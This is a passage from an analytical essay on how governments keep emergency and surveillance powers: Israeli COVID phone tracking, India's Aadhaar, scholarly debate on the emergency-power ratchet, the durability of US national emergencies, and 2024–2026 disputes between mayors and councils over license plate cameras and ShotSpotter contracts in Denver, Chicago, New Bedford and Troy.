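Comptroller Matanyahu Englman objected that the earlier tracking had isolated many people unnecessarily, Ynetnews reported. The High Court upheld the regulations on December 2, their last day, citing their short duration and the uncertainty about the variant. The government could probably have issued another set, but it announced the same day that it would let them expire. The official explanation was professional judgment, but Cahane thinks the real reason was that members of both the coalition and the opposition were lining up against the bill.

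In March 2020 the Israeli cabinet could not get legislative consent in time, so it used an emergency power that an earlier legislature had created, much as in the American cases. The Omicron tracking ended differently because an Israeli prime minister has no veto for opponents to override with a two-thirds vote. The regulations would expire unless the Knesset passed a bill, so opponents only had to look likely to defeat it.

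### Aadhaar starts without a law

India's government did not need an emergency to start Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a resident's photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans. Officials wanted it mainly to stop people from collecting welfare under false or duplicate names. On January 28, 2009, the Planning Commission, which drew up the government's economic plans, issued a notification creating the Unique Identification Authority of India to run the program. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, became the authority's chairman that summer.

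An executive notification is an administrative order that the government publishes in its gazette without a vote in Parliament. The government relied on the constitutional rule that its executive power extends to any subject on which Parliament can legislate. Its lawyers concluded that it could run the program without a statute unless Parliament passed one that said otherwise. This resembles an American claim of inherent power, but it is more ordinary in parliamentary government, where ministers answer to the legislature every day and run many programs without a specific statute.

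The authority issued the first identity number in September 2010. In December the government introduced a bill to establish the authority in law, and Parliament sent it to the Standing Committee on Finance, a panel of members from both houses chaired by Yashwant Sinha, an opposition politician and former finance minister.

The committee rejected the bill in December 2011. It found that the scheme had no clear purpose, that India had no general data protection law, and that fingerprint readers might fail for many manual workers, whose fingertips wear smooth. It also objected to enrolling people and issuing numbers while the bill was pending, which it considered as improper as making law by decree while a house of Parliament was in session.

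The rejection had no legal force, since Indian parliamentary committees only advise. In January 2012 the cabinet raised the authority's enrollment target from 200 million people to 600 million. Parliament also kept funding the authority in the annual budget. A majority could have cut the funds to stop Aadhaar, so these approvals weaken any claim that the whole legislature opposed it.

| Date | Event | Numbers issued, approximately |
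|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | First number issued | 1 |
| December 2011 | Committee rejects the bill | 100 million |
| Spring 2014 | General election campaign | 600 million |
| April 2016 | Days after the Aadhaar Act becomes law | 1 billion |
| September 2018 | Supreme Court rules on the act | 1.2 billion |
| December 2019 | Five months after Parliament amends the act | 1.25 billion |

Narendra Modi, then leading the opposition campaign, called Aadhaar a political gimmick in 2014. After winning the election, he kept and expanded the program. Abandoning it would have meant discarding identity numbers that some 600 million people already held and that welfare offices had begun to use. The number was officially voluntary, but agencies increasingly demanded it. The Supreme Court ordered in September 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking one, and in 2015 it limited the number's use to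 a few welfare programs while it considered the case.

### The 2016 act and the 2018 judgment

Modi's coalition controlled the lower house of Parliament but not the upper house. In March 2016 it introduced a new Aadhaar bill as a money bill, a category meant for taxes and public spending. The upper house can only recommend changes to a money bill, and the lower house is free to ignore them. The government justified the label by saying the bill concerned subsidies paid from public funds. The upper house recommended five amendments on March 16, and the lower house rejected all of them the same day.

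The act also declared that everything officials had done under the 2009 notification was valid under the new law. This covered about a billion enrollments made before any statute authorized them, including those made after the committee's rejection.

India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act on September 26, 2018, by four votes to one, in a case brought by a retired judge, K.S. Puttaswamy. The majority accepted the act's label as a money bill because it considered delivering subsidies the core of the act, and it upheld the clause validating earlier enrollment. The government could still require an Aadhaar number for welfare and income tax. But the court struck down the provision that let private companies demand identification through Aadhaar, along with the rules that made people link their number to their bank accounts and phones.

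Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, called the use of a money bill a fraud on the constitution and would have struck down the whole act. His objection has held up better than the majority's answer. Much of the act had little to do with spending, and in November 2019 another bench of the court doubted the majority's reasoning and referred the money bill question to a larger one.

### The ordinance of 2019

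Banks and phone companies had relied on Aadhaar to verify customers' identities cheaply, and the government wanted to let them use it again with the customer's consent. The lower house passed an amending bill on January 4, 2019. The upper house had not voted on it when the last session before the general election ended in February, so the bill was about to lapse.

On March 2 the president issued the same changes as an ordinance, a temporary law that the executive makes without a vote. Article 123 of the Indian constitution allows this when at least one house of Parliament is not sitting and the president is satisfied that immediate action is necessary. In practice the president follows the cabinet's advice. An ordinance has the same force as a law passed by Parliament, but it expires six weeks after Parliament meets again unless both houses pass it, and they can vote it down sooner.

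This power is broader than an American emergency declaration because it creates new law and does not depend on an earlier statute. It requires urgency but not a declared emergency. Ordinances expire by default, and because Parliament must meet at least every six months, one can last at most about seven and a half months. Governments have evaded this limit by reissuing expired ordinances. The state of Bihar kept some in force this way for up to 14 years before the Supreme Court condemned the practice in 1986.

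The Aadhaar ordinance was not very urgent. Companies had managed without Aadhaar for five months, and the main pressure came from the parliamentary calendar, much as it had when American export controls lapsed in the 1990s. Critics said the ordinance undid the 2018 judgment. The government answered that the court had objected to compulsory use and the lack of a proper law, and that the ordinance dealt with both by making use voluntary and writing it into statute.

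Modi won the election in May with a larger majority in the lower house. Both houses passed a replacement bill in early July 2019, before the ordinance expired, so the government did not need to reissue it.

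## Whether emergency powers outlast their emergencies

Israel's phone tracking ended in 2021 when the Knesset let the law behind it expire. India's Aadhaar ordinance became permanent law within about four months. Some scholars argue that governments keep much of the power they gain in a crisis. Others reply that many crisis powers lapse or shrink, and that lawmakers may have good reasons to keep the rest.

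### The ratchet argument

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the first view in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of American government from the 1890s onward. He argues that government takes on new powers during a war or depression and gives up only some of them afterward, so its power ratchets up beyond what it would have been without the crisis. That claim is hard to test. American government was also growing in peacetime, so finding it larger after a war than before proves little.

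Higgs thought the ratchet held because of both institutions and beliefs. Wartime agencies lobby to stay open, with support from the businesses they pay, and people who have lived under controls get used to them. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the nation's banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law. Becky Little recounts on History.com that his banking emergency was still in force forty years later. Higgs did not think every crisis had this effect. Grover Cleveland's administration took on few new powers in the depression of 1893, which Higgs attributed to the beliefs of the time.

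Governments reassure the public that emergency measures will stay within a certain period, territory or group of people. The legal scholar Oren Gross called this the assumption of separation in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) and argued that it usually proves wrong. In a shorter essay, *Misguided Response*, he added that the assumption makes people more willing to tolerate extraordinary measures.

His main example is the right to silence in the United Kingdom. In 1988, after a bomb killed eight soldiers in Northern Ireland, the government let courts there hold a suspect's silence against him. Ministers presented the change as a measure against terrorists, but the order covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. Parliament extended almost the same rules to England and Wales in 1994. Many who objected in 1994 had not objected in 1988, which weakened their case.

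Gross also compared emergency powers to a drug that a patient needs in growing doses, because the powers officials use in one crisis become the starting point for the next. He found that legislatures commonly make temporary emergency laws permanent.

He argued that in a grave crisis, officials should break the law openly and let the public decide afterward whether to punish them or approve what they did. This would keep bad precedents out of the law. The approach could not have worked for Stellar Wind while the program was secret, and Congress did not shield the cooperating phone companies until 2008.

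### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, thought open lawbreaking could get out of control. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed letting the executive act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was out of session. The emergency would then end unless legislators approved it, and each renewal would need a larger majority. In the US Congress, with every member voting, his percentages would work like this:

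| Stage | Share needed | Votes to continue | Votes that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months after the executive acts alone | Simple majority | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 and 60 | 175 or 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 and 70 | 131 or 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 and 80 | 88 or 21 |

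After six to eight months, continuing the emergency would require 80 percent of the vote, so in Ackerman's example, a vote of 79 to 21 to continue would end it. He expected legislators to back the president at first, when the public was frightened, and later to cite that support to defend voting no. A president who knew this would use the powers more cautiously from the start.

Under the National Emergencies Act, 34 senators can keep an emergency going by blocking an override of the president's veto. Ackerman's plan would require increasingly large majorities to extend an emergency, so that eventually 21 senators could end it. President Trump's 2019 border emergency would have ended before then, since only 182 representatives voted to keep it in the first House vote.

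Ackerman designed his plan with the mass detention of terrorism suspects in mind. It would work badly for most American emergencies, which are the legal basis for financial sanctions. Renewing 47 emergencies every two months would take 282 votes a year in each chamber. Congress would probably move the uncontroversial ones into ordinary statutes, as it did with export controls in 2018, and those statutes might never expire.

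Ackerman conceded that a constitutional amendment was not achievable and suggested that Congress enact much of his plan for limiting emergency powers by statute. But a later Congress could repeal that statute by a simple majority, or pass a separate law granting the same powers. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected more fundamentally to setting aside the ordinary Constitution in times of danger.

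A newer proposal drops the escalating percentages. After the 2026 midterms, Somin and Joshua Braver called for short expiry dates, congressional approval and closer review by judges in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026), according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Requiring approval would matter most, because a president would then need majorities in both chambers to continue an emergency, rather than a third of one chamber to keep Congress from ending it.

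### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think judges should usually defer to the executive in a crisis. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they criticized the ratchet theory, one of the main arguments against such deference.

Posner and Vermeule doubted the theory that every crisis permanently reduces liberty. If it were true, they argued, Americans would have very little liberty left after two centuries of wars and panics, yet civil liberties are broader now than they were in 1918. They also saw no good explanation of why a legislature that granted a power could not take it back. People may get used to emergency measures, but they may also come to resent them. Some powers may deserve to survive, because a crisis can reveal that the old rules were too strict. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggested that support for new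 security measures might simply reflect revised estimates of the harms involved.

The objection about two centuries of crises counts against the claim that emergency powers never shrink after a crisis, but it does not refute Higgs, who expected them to shrink partway. The FBI's warrantless wiretaps also fit his milder claim. The FBI used far fewer of them by the late 1960s, but the practice outlasted the war that had justified it by more than 30 years.

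Posner and Vermeule's argument is stronger when they ask how much power the executive should have had. Vermeule (2008) accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. An emergency power can last a long time without being excessive. Few members of Congress, for instance, wanted export controls to end.

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that legislatures can supervise a crisis, because they have less information than the executive and act more slowly. Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, argues that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do. The 2004 fight over Stellar Wind partly supports this view, since a president facing reelection gave way to the threat of a scandal. But the public could not judge that program until a newspaper exposed it. Their argument is also weaker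 for renewals than for the first days of a crisis, because Congress does not need to act quickly to decide whether a 20-year-old emergency should continue.

### American emergencies still in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 24, 2026. Based on the status of each entry, 47 were still in force. Presidents had renewed 44 of them in the previous 12 months, and the other three were less than a year old. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, published in March, put the number at 48. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in force at the start of 2019.

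| Age in June 2026 | Number in force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 12 | Iran, 1979 |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 | Foreign hacking, 2015 |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | Telecommunications supply chain, 2019 |
| Less than 5 years | 13 | Energy, 2025 |

The median emergency was about 11 years old. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency George W. Bush declared after the September 11 attacks, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Some emergencies have stayed in force after their practical provisions ended. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the practical provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

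Counting the emergencies in force on a single day exaggerates how long emergencies last, because the count includes every long one and misses most of the short ones. Tracking a group of emergencies from their declaration is fairer. Presidents declared 56 emergencies by the end of 2015, and 24 of those, or 43 percent, were still in force in June 2026. The other 32 had ended, including those over apartheid South Africa and the civil war in Liberia. That is too many to support the view that presidents never give up emergency powers. The 43 percent slightly understates how many persisted, because presidents replaced several of the emergencies they ended with new ones on the same subject.

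Of the national emergencies that have ended, Congress ended only the one over COVID-19. Presidents revoked most of the others, and about five seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. The Brennan Center found that the 1995 emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but Trump treated it as continuing.

Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term from 1981 until early 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump declared 11 in the first 17 months of his second term. As of April 2026, he was on pace to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders that did not rely on IEEPA, the sanctions law, as in an average presidential term this century, according to Lawfare.

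Each emergency declaration gives the president access to powers in many other laws. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018) covers 137 powers that a president can activate alone and 13 more that need a declaration by Congress. One of them lets the president close radio stations or take control of them. Michael McConnell, a former federal appeals judge, argued in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power has only expanded since 2001. The number of declarations supports this for emergencies, but the 2015 surveillance reform and the 2026 tariff ruling both limited executive power.

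Only four of the 47 emergencies are mainly about technology. They cover export controls, foreign hacking, the telecommunications supply chain and American investment in Chinese technology. All four restrict dealings with foreigners, and none keeps a government system running. Stellar Wind is not on the list because it ran on secret presidential orders. The ages of declared emergencies are therefore weak evidence of how long surveillance systems last.

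The technology emergencies show that a declaration can spread to new subjects, as Gross predicted. Trump declared the supply chain emergency in May 2019 to deal with foreign communications equipment, and 15 months later he used it to try to ban TikTok, though judges blocked the ban. Obama declared the 2015 emergency to punish foreign hackers. Later presidents used it to seek records on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Joe Biden amended it again in his 2023 order on AI.

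### Emergencies and democratic decline abroad

Cross-country studies test a broader claim, that emergencies damage democracy itself. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) estimated that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), raised the estimate to 75 percent. With that increase, a country with a 4 percent chance of decline in an ordinary year would have a 7 percent chance under a state of emergency.

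The change from 59 to 75 percent suggests that the size of the effect depends on the method. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, and a leader who plans to weaken democracy may declare one for that purpose. For this reason, the 2019 draft compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

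Posner and Vermeule argued in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democratic failure is no more likely in an emergency than in normal times. They were mainly concerned with how well an established democracy like the United States makes decisions. The study of 60 democracies measured democratic decline across countries, including much weaker democracies, so it only partly answers their argument.

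Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, coded the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that nine in ten constitutions now have such rules. They also found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency advantages, though they had expected the rules to help governments cope. They suspected that some governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

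Formal emergency powers may not be the main danger. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, compares three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy and tentatively rates emergency powers a smaller threat than the growth of the state's security apparatus or the damage to democratic politics. That fits the surveillance cases, in which agencies kept databases and staff after the original legal basis was gone.

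These studies contain almost nothing about particular technologies. They compare whole countries year by year, and most rely on formal declarations or constitutional texts. A record of declared emergencies would miss Aadhaar, which began without one. It also could not show when the Shin Bet started or stopped tracking patients, because Israel's state of emergency is continuous. The Israel Democracy Institute found a similar gap in its comparison of emergencies and democratic decline. It described presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi as amounting to undeclared rule by decree.

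### Whether expiry dates lead to real review

A sunset clause is the obvious way to limit how long emergency powers last, but legislators can renew the powers or make them permanent. Gross doubted in 2003 that the sunsets in the USA PATRIOT Act would make much difference, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent. In Britain, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act as a temporary measure in 1974, after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001.

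But Section 215 was one of the two sections that Congress did not make permanent in 2006, and its next deadlines forced the reform of 2015 and the lapse of 2020. The federal privacy board published its findings on the phone records system weeks before the 2020 deadline, in time for the debate.

Most research on sunsets consists of case studies like these, which cannot show how often review is serious. Scholars tend to pick famous laws, and legislators put sunsets mainly on powers they already distrust. Comparing laws with and without sunsets would therefore not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of that distrust.

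The cases suggest that who must act at the deadline affects whether emergency powers lapse. Presidents have let very few emergencies lapse, because renewal takes one signed notice. Legislatures that must pass a bill have missed deadlines on export controls, phone records and foreign surveillance, although in two of those three cases the government continued under another legal basis.

A sunset also leaves existing equipment in place. When Biden ended the first border emergency, the wall sections it had funded stayed up.

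## Mayors, councils and police surveillance contracts, 2024 to 2026

Cities often pay a company for police surveillance as a service instead of owning the equipment, so the contract largely determines whether the equipment keeps running. By contrast, the government owns the border wall sections that stayed up after Biden ended the border emergency. The mayor of Troy, New York, declared an emergency to keep license plate cameras, but mayors elsewhere kept surveillance equipment by using their ordinary power to sign contracts. Some of those contracts were too small to need a council vote.

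### How a camera contract works

In Denver, the mayor signs every contract, the city attorney approves it, and the finance manager and the auditor countersign it, according to a Denver International Airport (2024) presentation. The city council votes only on contracts worth more than $500,000. Councils in other cities vote on smaller contracts. In Everett, Washington, the council approved a $225,000 contract with Flock Safety, the company that supplies most of the cameras in these disputes (City of Everett, 2024).

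Spending thresholds spare councils from voting on every routine purchase, but they are based on price, and license plate cameras are cheap. In 2025 Flock's price for keeping 111 cameras in Denver for two more years was $666,000, or about $3,000 per camera per year. At that rate a mayor could rent 166 cameras for a year without a council vote.

Unlike Troy's self-renewing contract, one with a fixed end date expires unless it is renewed. That should help a council that wants the cameras gone, but much less if the mayor can sign the next contract alone.

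Flock usually keeps ownership of the cameras, and the customer owns the data, with some limits. In Denver, Flock owned the cameras even though public money had paid to install them, according to Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site. The City of Berkeley (2026) published a warning from its police oversight board that Flock's terms let it transfer the agreement, without the city's consent, to any company that buys Flock. The terms also give Flock a permanent license to keep anonymized versions of the data after the contract ends.

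### Denver

Denver's police began using 111 cameras at 70 intersections in 2024, in what the city called a pilot. In early 2025 Mayor Mike Johnston's office proposed a two-year extension, which cost enough to need a council vote. By then many residents and council members feared that the data would reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. Colorado law forbids local police to cooperate with ICE.

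Johnston's office withdrew its support and, on May 5, asked the council to vote the proposal down. The council rejected it 12–0, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected*. The mayor's office also said it would extend the pilot and keep using the system.

The council rejected one contract but did not ban the cameras, so Johnston could still look for deals that did not need its approval, and his office found two.

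| Denver contract | Price | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| Flock pilot, to February 2025 | $339,450 | None needed |
| Proposed two-year Flock extension | $666,000 | Rejected 12–0, May 2025 |
| Flock contract, to October 2025 | Just under $500,000 | None |
| Flock extension, to March 2026 | Free | None |
| Axon contract, one year from 2026 | $150,000 | Approved 7–6, March 2026 |

The second deal, which Johnston announced on October 22, 2025, kept the cameras running for five more months at no cost. Any charge would probably have pushed the total past $500,000. Flock had a good reason to provide the service for free, because the mayor's office planned to bring the council a long-term contract in the spring. Colorado Politics (2025) reported questions about whether accepting free service from a company that wanted a contract broke the city's ethics rules.

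The extension included new protections. Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City’s Use of Flock License Plate Readers* reported that Flock would owe $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with a federal agency. Officers could no longer search the system for reasons related to immigration or reproductive health care. Outside police departments seeking access had to promise not to pass data to the federal government for immigration enforcement, and the state attorney general could prosecute them if they broke the promise. Before that, more than 80 law enforcement agencies and four FBI agents in Colorado had been able to use Denver's data, according to Denver7.

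Councilman Kevin Flynn thought these terms were good enough, but Councilwoman Jamie Torres disagreed and called the decision to avoid a vote "pretty reprehensible". Councilwoman Flor Alvidrez learned of the extension from the news. Johnston's policy director, Tim Hoffman, said he understood the frustration but thought most people agreed that the technology worked.

Hoffman later credited the cameras with 528 arrests and 446 recovered vehicles since the summer of 2024. The figures show that officers used the system a lot, but not how many of those arrests they would have made without it.

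Nine of the 13 council members then signed a letter asking the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, not to sign the extension. O'Brien promised to check whether the city had split the contract on purpose to get around the council, according to CBS News' *Denver City Council seeks to block Flock cameras contract*. Nine votes would exceed the two thirds usually needed to override a veto, so the council might have been able to pass a binding ordinance on the cameras. That would have been harder than signing a letter, since some members who distrusted Flock still wanted plate readers from another company.

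O'Brien refused to countersign the contract in February 2026, citing the risk of liability if personal data leaked. He told CBS News that city records showed 80 percent of the people with access to the data worked outside Denver's public safety department (*Denver auditor refuses to sign city's current contract with Flock Group*). Police had said in October that only their own department still had access, so his figure may include people who had lost it by then.

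The mayor's office replied that the contract had taken effect when Johnston signed it, and that the auditor could check only whether the city had the right approvals, paperwork and money. O'Brien thought the city charter let him refuse over a liability. An earlier statement by a city department weakened the mayor's claim that the contract was already in effect. When Have I Been Flocked asked for the text of the extension the previous fall, city departments declined to release it, and one said it could do so once the contract was final.

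The dispute over the charter made little practical difference because the cameras were already running. The extension was also free, so O'Brien had no payment to hold up.

Days after the refusal, Johnston announced that Denver would replace Flock with Axon, which already supplied its police with body cameras and Tasers. The new contract was for 50 cameras, down from 111. Axon would keep data for 21 days instead of 30 and had no national search network, and only Denver police would have access, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock*. Flock has maintained that it does not work with immigration authorities and that its customers control their data.

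The mayor's office said this contract would need the council's approval, although it was far below the threshold. The council received the text on March 13, five days before a committee vote, according to a letter from critics, *Denver Surveillance Task Force Members and Community Organizations Urge "No" Vote*. The council approved the Axon deal 7–6 on March 31, the day the Flock extension ran out. City officials confirmed that Flock's cameras came down that day, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026).

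Councilwoman Sarah Parady, who voted no, wanted a law on surveillance technology passed first. She objected that the contract left decisions about future expansion entirely to the police and the mayor, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*. Flynn answered that Denver could cancel the contract at any time.

In May 2025, council members could vote no knowing that the mayor planned to keep the cameras on. In March 2026, the Flock cameras were coming down, so a second rejection would have left Denver without plate readers unless Johnston found another way around the council. That prospect and the stricter terms probably won over some members. By then the cameras had run for almost 11 months since the unanimous 2025 vote.

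### Chicago

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, used the same control over contracts to end the city's use of ShotSpotter, which the council wanted to keep. The system uses acoustic sensors to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its maker, SoundThinking, had more than 2,000 sensors on the city's South and West sides, and Chicago had paid more than $53 million for the system since 2018.

Johnson had promised in his campaign to get rid of ShotSpotter. According to WBEZ (2024), his office said in February 2024 that it would extend the contract through the summer, including the Democratic National Convention, and then let it end. In May the council voted 34–14 to require its approval before the city removed the sensors from any ward, but Johnson ignored the order.

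On September 18 the council tried again, voting 33–14 for an ordinance that would let the police superintendent, Larry Snelling, sign a contract with SoundThinking. The city still turned ShotSpotter off four days later. WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision* explained why the ordinance was unlikely to work. Snelling liked ShotSpotter, but Johnson had appointed him and could fire him, and city rules did not let a department head bypass the normal bidding process. The council could not easily go to court, since it had no lawyer of its own and could not spend money without the mayor's authorization unless it overrode a veto.

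Johnson had said he would veto the measure, but in October he decided not to, and his office said the ordinance could not be enforced. "The procurement rests in the executive branch," he told reporters, according to WTTW News' *Johnson Won’t Veto City Council’s Rebuke of His Decision to Scrap ShotSpotter* (2024).

Budgeting for a ShotSpotter replacement had not gotten supporters a final contract by June 2026. Chicago's 2025 budget included $9 million for a replacement, and its 2026 budget had $5 million that could pay for one, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. Johnson said in February 2026 that he would not sign anything until officials could "find something that works". CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take* reported that nine companies had bid by April 2025, but that in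 June 2026 the city's procurement chief did not expect a final contract until February 2027.

Johnson had reason to doubt the system, since a 2021 audit by the city's inspector general had found that fewer than one in ten alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. Supporters answered that the system sent officers to gunshot victims when nobody had called 911. Some council members wanted to settle the argument with data, but SoundThinking, not the city, owned the records the sensors had produced.

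A council can stop a purchase by refusing to fund it, but approving money does not make a mayor spend it. Johnson also had an easier job than Denver's mayor, Johnston, because he only had to let a contract expire, while Johnston had to find a new deal each time one ran out.

### Police chiefs and the off switch

In some cities the police chief shut off the cameras before the council voted. Mountain View, California, had 30 Flock cameras. In early 2026 a police audit found that federal and state agencies had used the city's data in violation of its policies. The Berkeley board wrote that Flock had enabled a nationwide access setting without telling Mountain View. Police Chief Mike Canfield turned the cameras off on February 2. On February 24 the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*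 (2026).

Police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, began using Flock cameras around late 2024 without asking for public comment, and in 2026 the city council asked its attorney whether it had any authority over them, The New Bedford Light reported. In August 2026 Police Chief Jason Thody suspended all 20 cameras after an officer was accused of using them to track a former romantic partner. The council then voted unanimously to ask the city to cover or remove the cameras until the council could pass a law. It could only ask because the chief, whom the mayor appoints, had authority over the cameras, according to GBH.

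In September, New Bedford's council passed a temporary ordinance to continue the shutdown, but Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed it. His administration had meanwhile given Flock written notice on October 8 that it would not renew the contract, which ended on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*). Mitchell still wanted plate readers under rules of his own, and thought his proposal could be "the national model". A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*).

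On November 25 the council overrode the veto 8–3, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Mitchell said the members had decided to "throw the baby out with the bathwater", according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026).

After the override, the mayor could no longer bring the Flock cameras back on his own. Thody had already turned them off, and the contract had expired two weeks earlier, but a suspension by the chief lasts only as long as the chief and the mayor want it to.

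### Cameras that stayed up

Cameras sometimes stayed up for weeks after a council voted to end the contract. Verona, Wisconsin, asked Flock several times to take down its three cameras after the council voted to stop using them. Flock told city employees not to remove the equipment themselves, and one Flock employee was not sure whether the company could disable the cameras remotely. A work order also scheduled the cameras for maintenance. City workers covered them with black plastic bags until Flock came to remove them, according to emails that 404 Media obtained for *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’*.

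A Flock spokesperson said the confusion arose because Verona had chosen not to renew its contract instead of canceling it midway. A contract that is not renewed normally runs to its end date, and the company may have a right to leave its cameras in place until then. But Verona's mayor, Luke Diaz, said he was certain the cameras were still working after the contract had ended. 404 Media found that several other cities had also covered their cameras with bags because they did not know whether they could legally take them down or whether the cameras had stopped recording.

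A city could avoid most of this by writing a removal date and a shutoff procedure into the contract before signing it.

### Ordinances on the technology itself

Some councils have started to regulate the technology directly, so their say no longer depends on a contract's price. In November 2026 the council in Quincy, Massachusetts, gave itself more oversight of surveillance technology across the city, according to *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (Boston 25 News, 2026).

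The city council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted 9–3 to ban automated license plate readers, and Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto. *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, 2026) reported that the state's police chiefs backed him, arguing that Providence's cameras help departments across Rhode Island find missing people and stolen cars. The council needs ten votes to override a veto, one more than the ban received.

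## Troy, New York: an emergency declared to keep license plate cameras, 2026

Troy's city council, unlike Providence's, had enough votes to override a mayor's veto. All seven members are Democrats, an override takes five votes, and the council overrode Mayor Carmella Mantello, a Republican, twice in the fall of 2026. But by the first override, the cameras that the council had tried to stop paying for in April had been running for more than five months on money Mantello spent under an emergency declaration.

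### From a pilot to 26 cameras

Troy is a city of about 52,000 people on the Hudson River, near Albany. Its police joined a pilot of Flock Safety's cameras in 2021, after a series of drive-by shootings. They later expanded it to 26 cameras under a contract now worth $156,000 over two years (Gowen, *Citizen Protests against Flock AI Cameras Go Viral*, *The Washington Post*, 2026).

Spending above $35,000 normally needs the council's approval. Council President Sue Steele said the police had installed the cameras without it, while Deputy Police Chief Steven Barker said his department had followed the normal procurement procedure. Both could be right about the early years, because at Troy's current price of $3,000 per camera per year, a pilot of 11 cameras would have stayed under the limit. The full set of 26 costs more than twice the limit.

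Most of the council members who objected in 2026 had taken office only that year, according to WAMC's *Troy takes steps toward Flock camera compromise* (2026). Republicans still controlled the council during the debate over the 2025 budget.

The dispute started when a resident, Dierdre Shea, noticed a camera near home in the summer of 2025. Shea asked a council member about it the next January. According to WAMC's *Some Troy residents want city's all-democrat council to reject renewal* (2026), Shea learned that the camera had been there since 2023. Shea wrote to neighbors in February, and they began to organize. Police said nobody had complained about the cameras before 2026. That is weak evidence that residents accepted them, since Steele said even the council had not known they were there.

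### The March hearing and the renewal clause

Mantello first described the council's vote as a choice between vendors. She said the vote would not decide whether Troy kept its cameras, and that removing them could be a first step toward defunding the police, according to WGY's *Troy City Council Debates Future of Police Traffic Cameras* (2026). Steele denied any such plan. Some residents feared that immigration agents could get the data. Mantello answered that Troy did not share it with federal agencies, but the police had been taking part in Flock's national database until they paused participation in March after the outcry.

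More than 150 people came to the council's six-hour meeting on March 19. Police Chief Dan DeWolf said the cameras had helped officers assist a person in crisis that week. Barker said they recorded only license plates and each vehicle's make, model and color, and that the system deleted the data after 30 days. Gowen said Flock's product can also identify a vehicle by its bumper stickers or gun rack.

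Council member Noreen McKee, who later wrote the law restricting the cameras, did not oppose the technology itself. She told Simmons (2026), in *City of Troy officials and residents engaged in heated debate*, that she would want the police to check the cameras if someone stole her car, but that the city also had to protect privacy. The council tabled the contract.

By the time of the hearing, the council may have had nothing left to decide. Under its written terms, the contract ran to March 31 and renewed automatically unless one side gave at least 30 days' notice, so the last day to stop the renewal was March 1, 18 days before the hearing. Members said they had received the renewal legislation only after that deadline. The city said Flock was "on standby" while the council considered it. Mantello later said that the council's delay had led to the automatic renewal, according to *Troy residents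 remain opposed to Flock Safety cameras* (Shrestha, 2026). That explanation works only if Flock had agreed to wait for the vote.

Steele accused Mantello of deliberately holding the contract back until the last moment. She did not prove intent, but she said the council had long asked for the contract without getting it. The administration bears most of the responsibility for the missed deadline because it had the contract and could read the notice clause.

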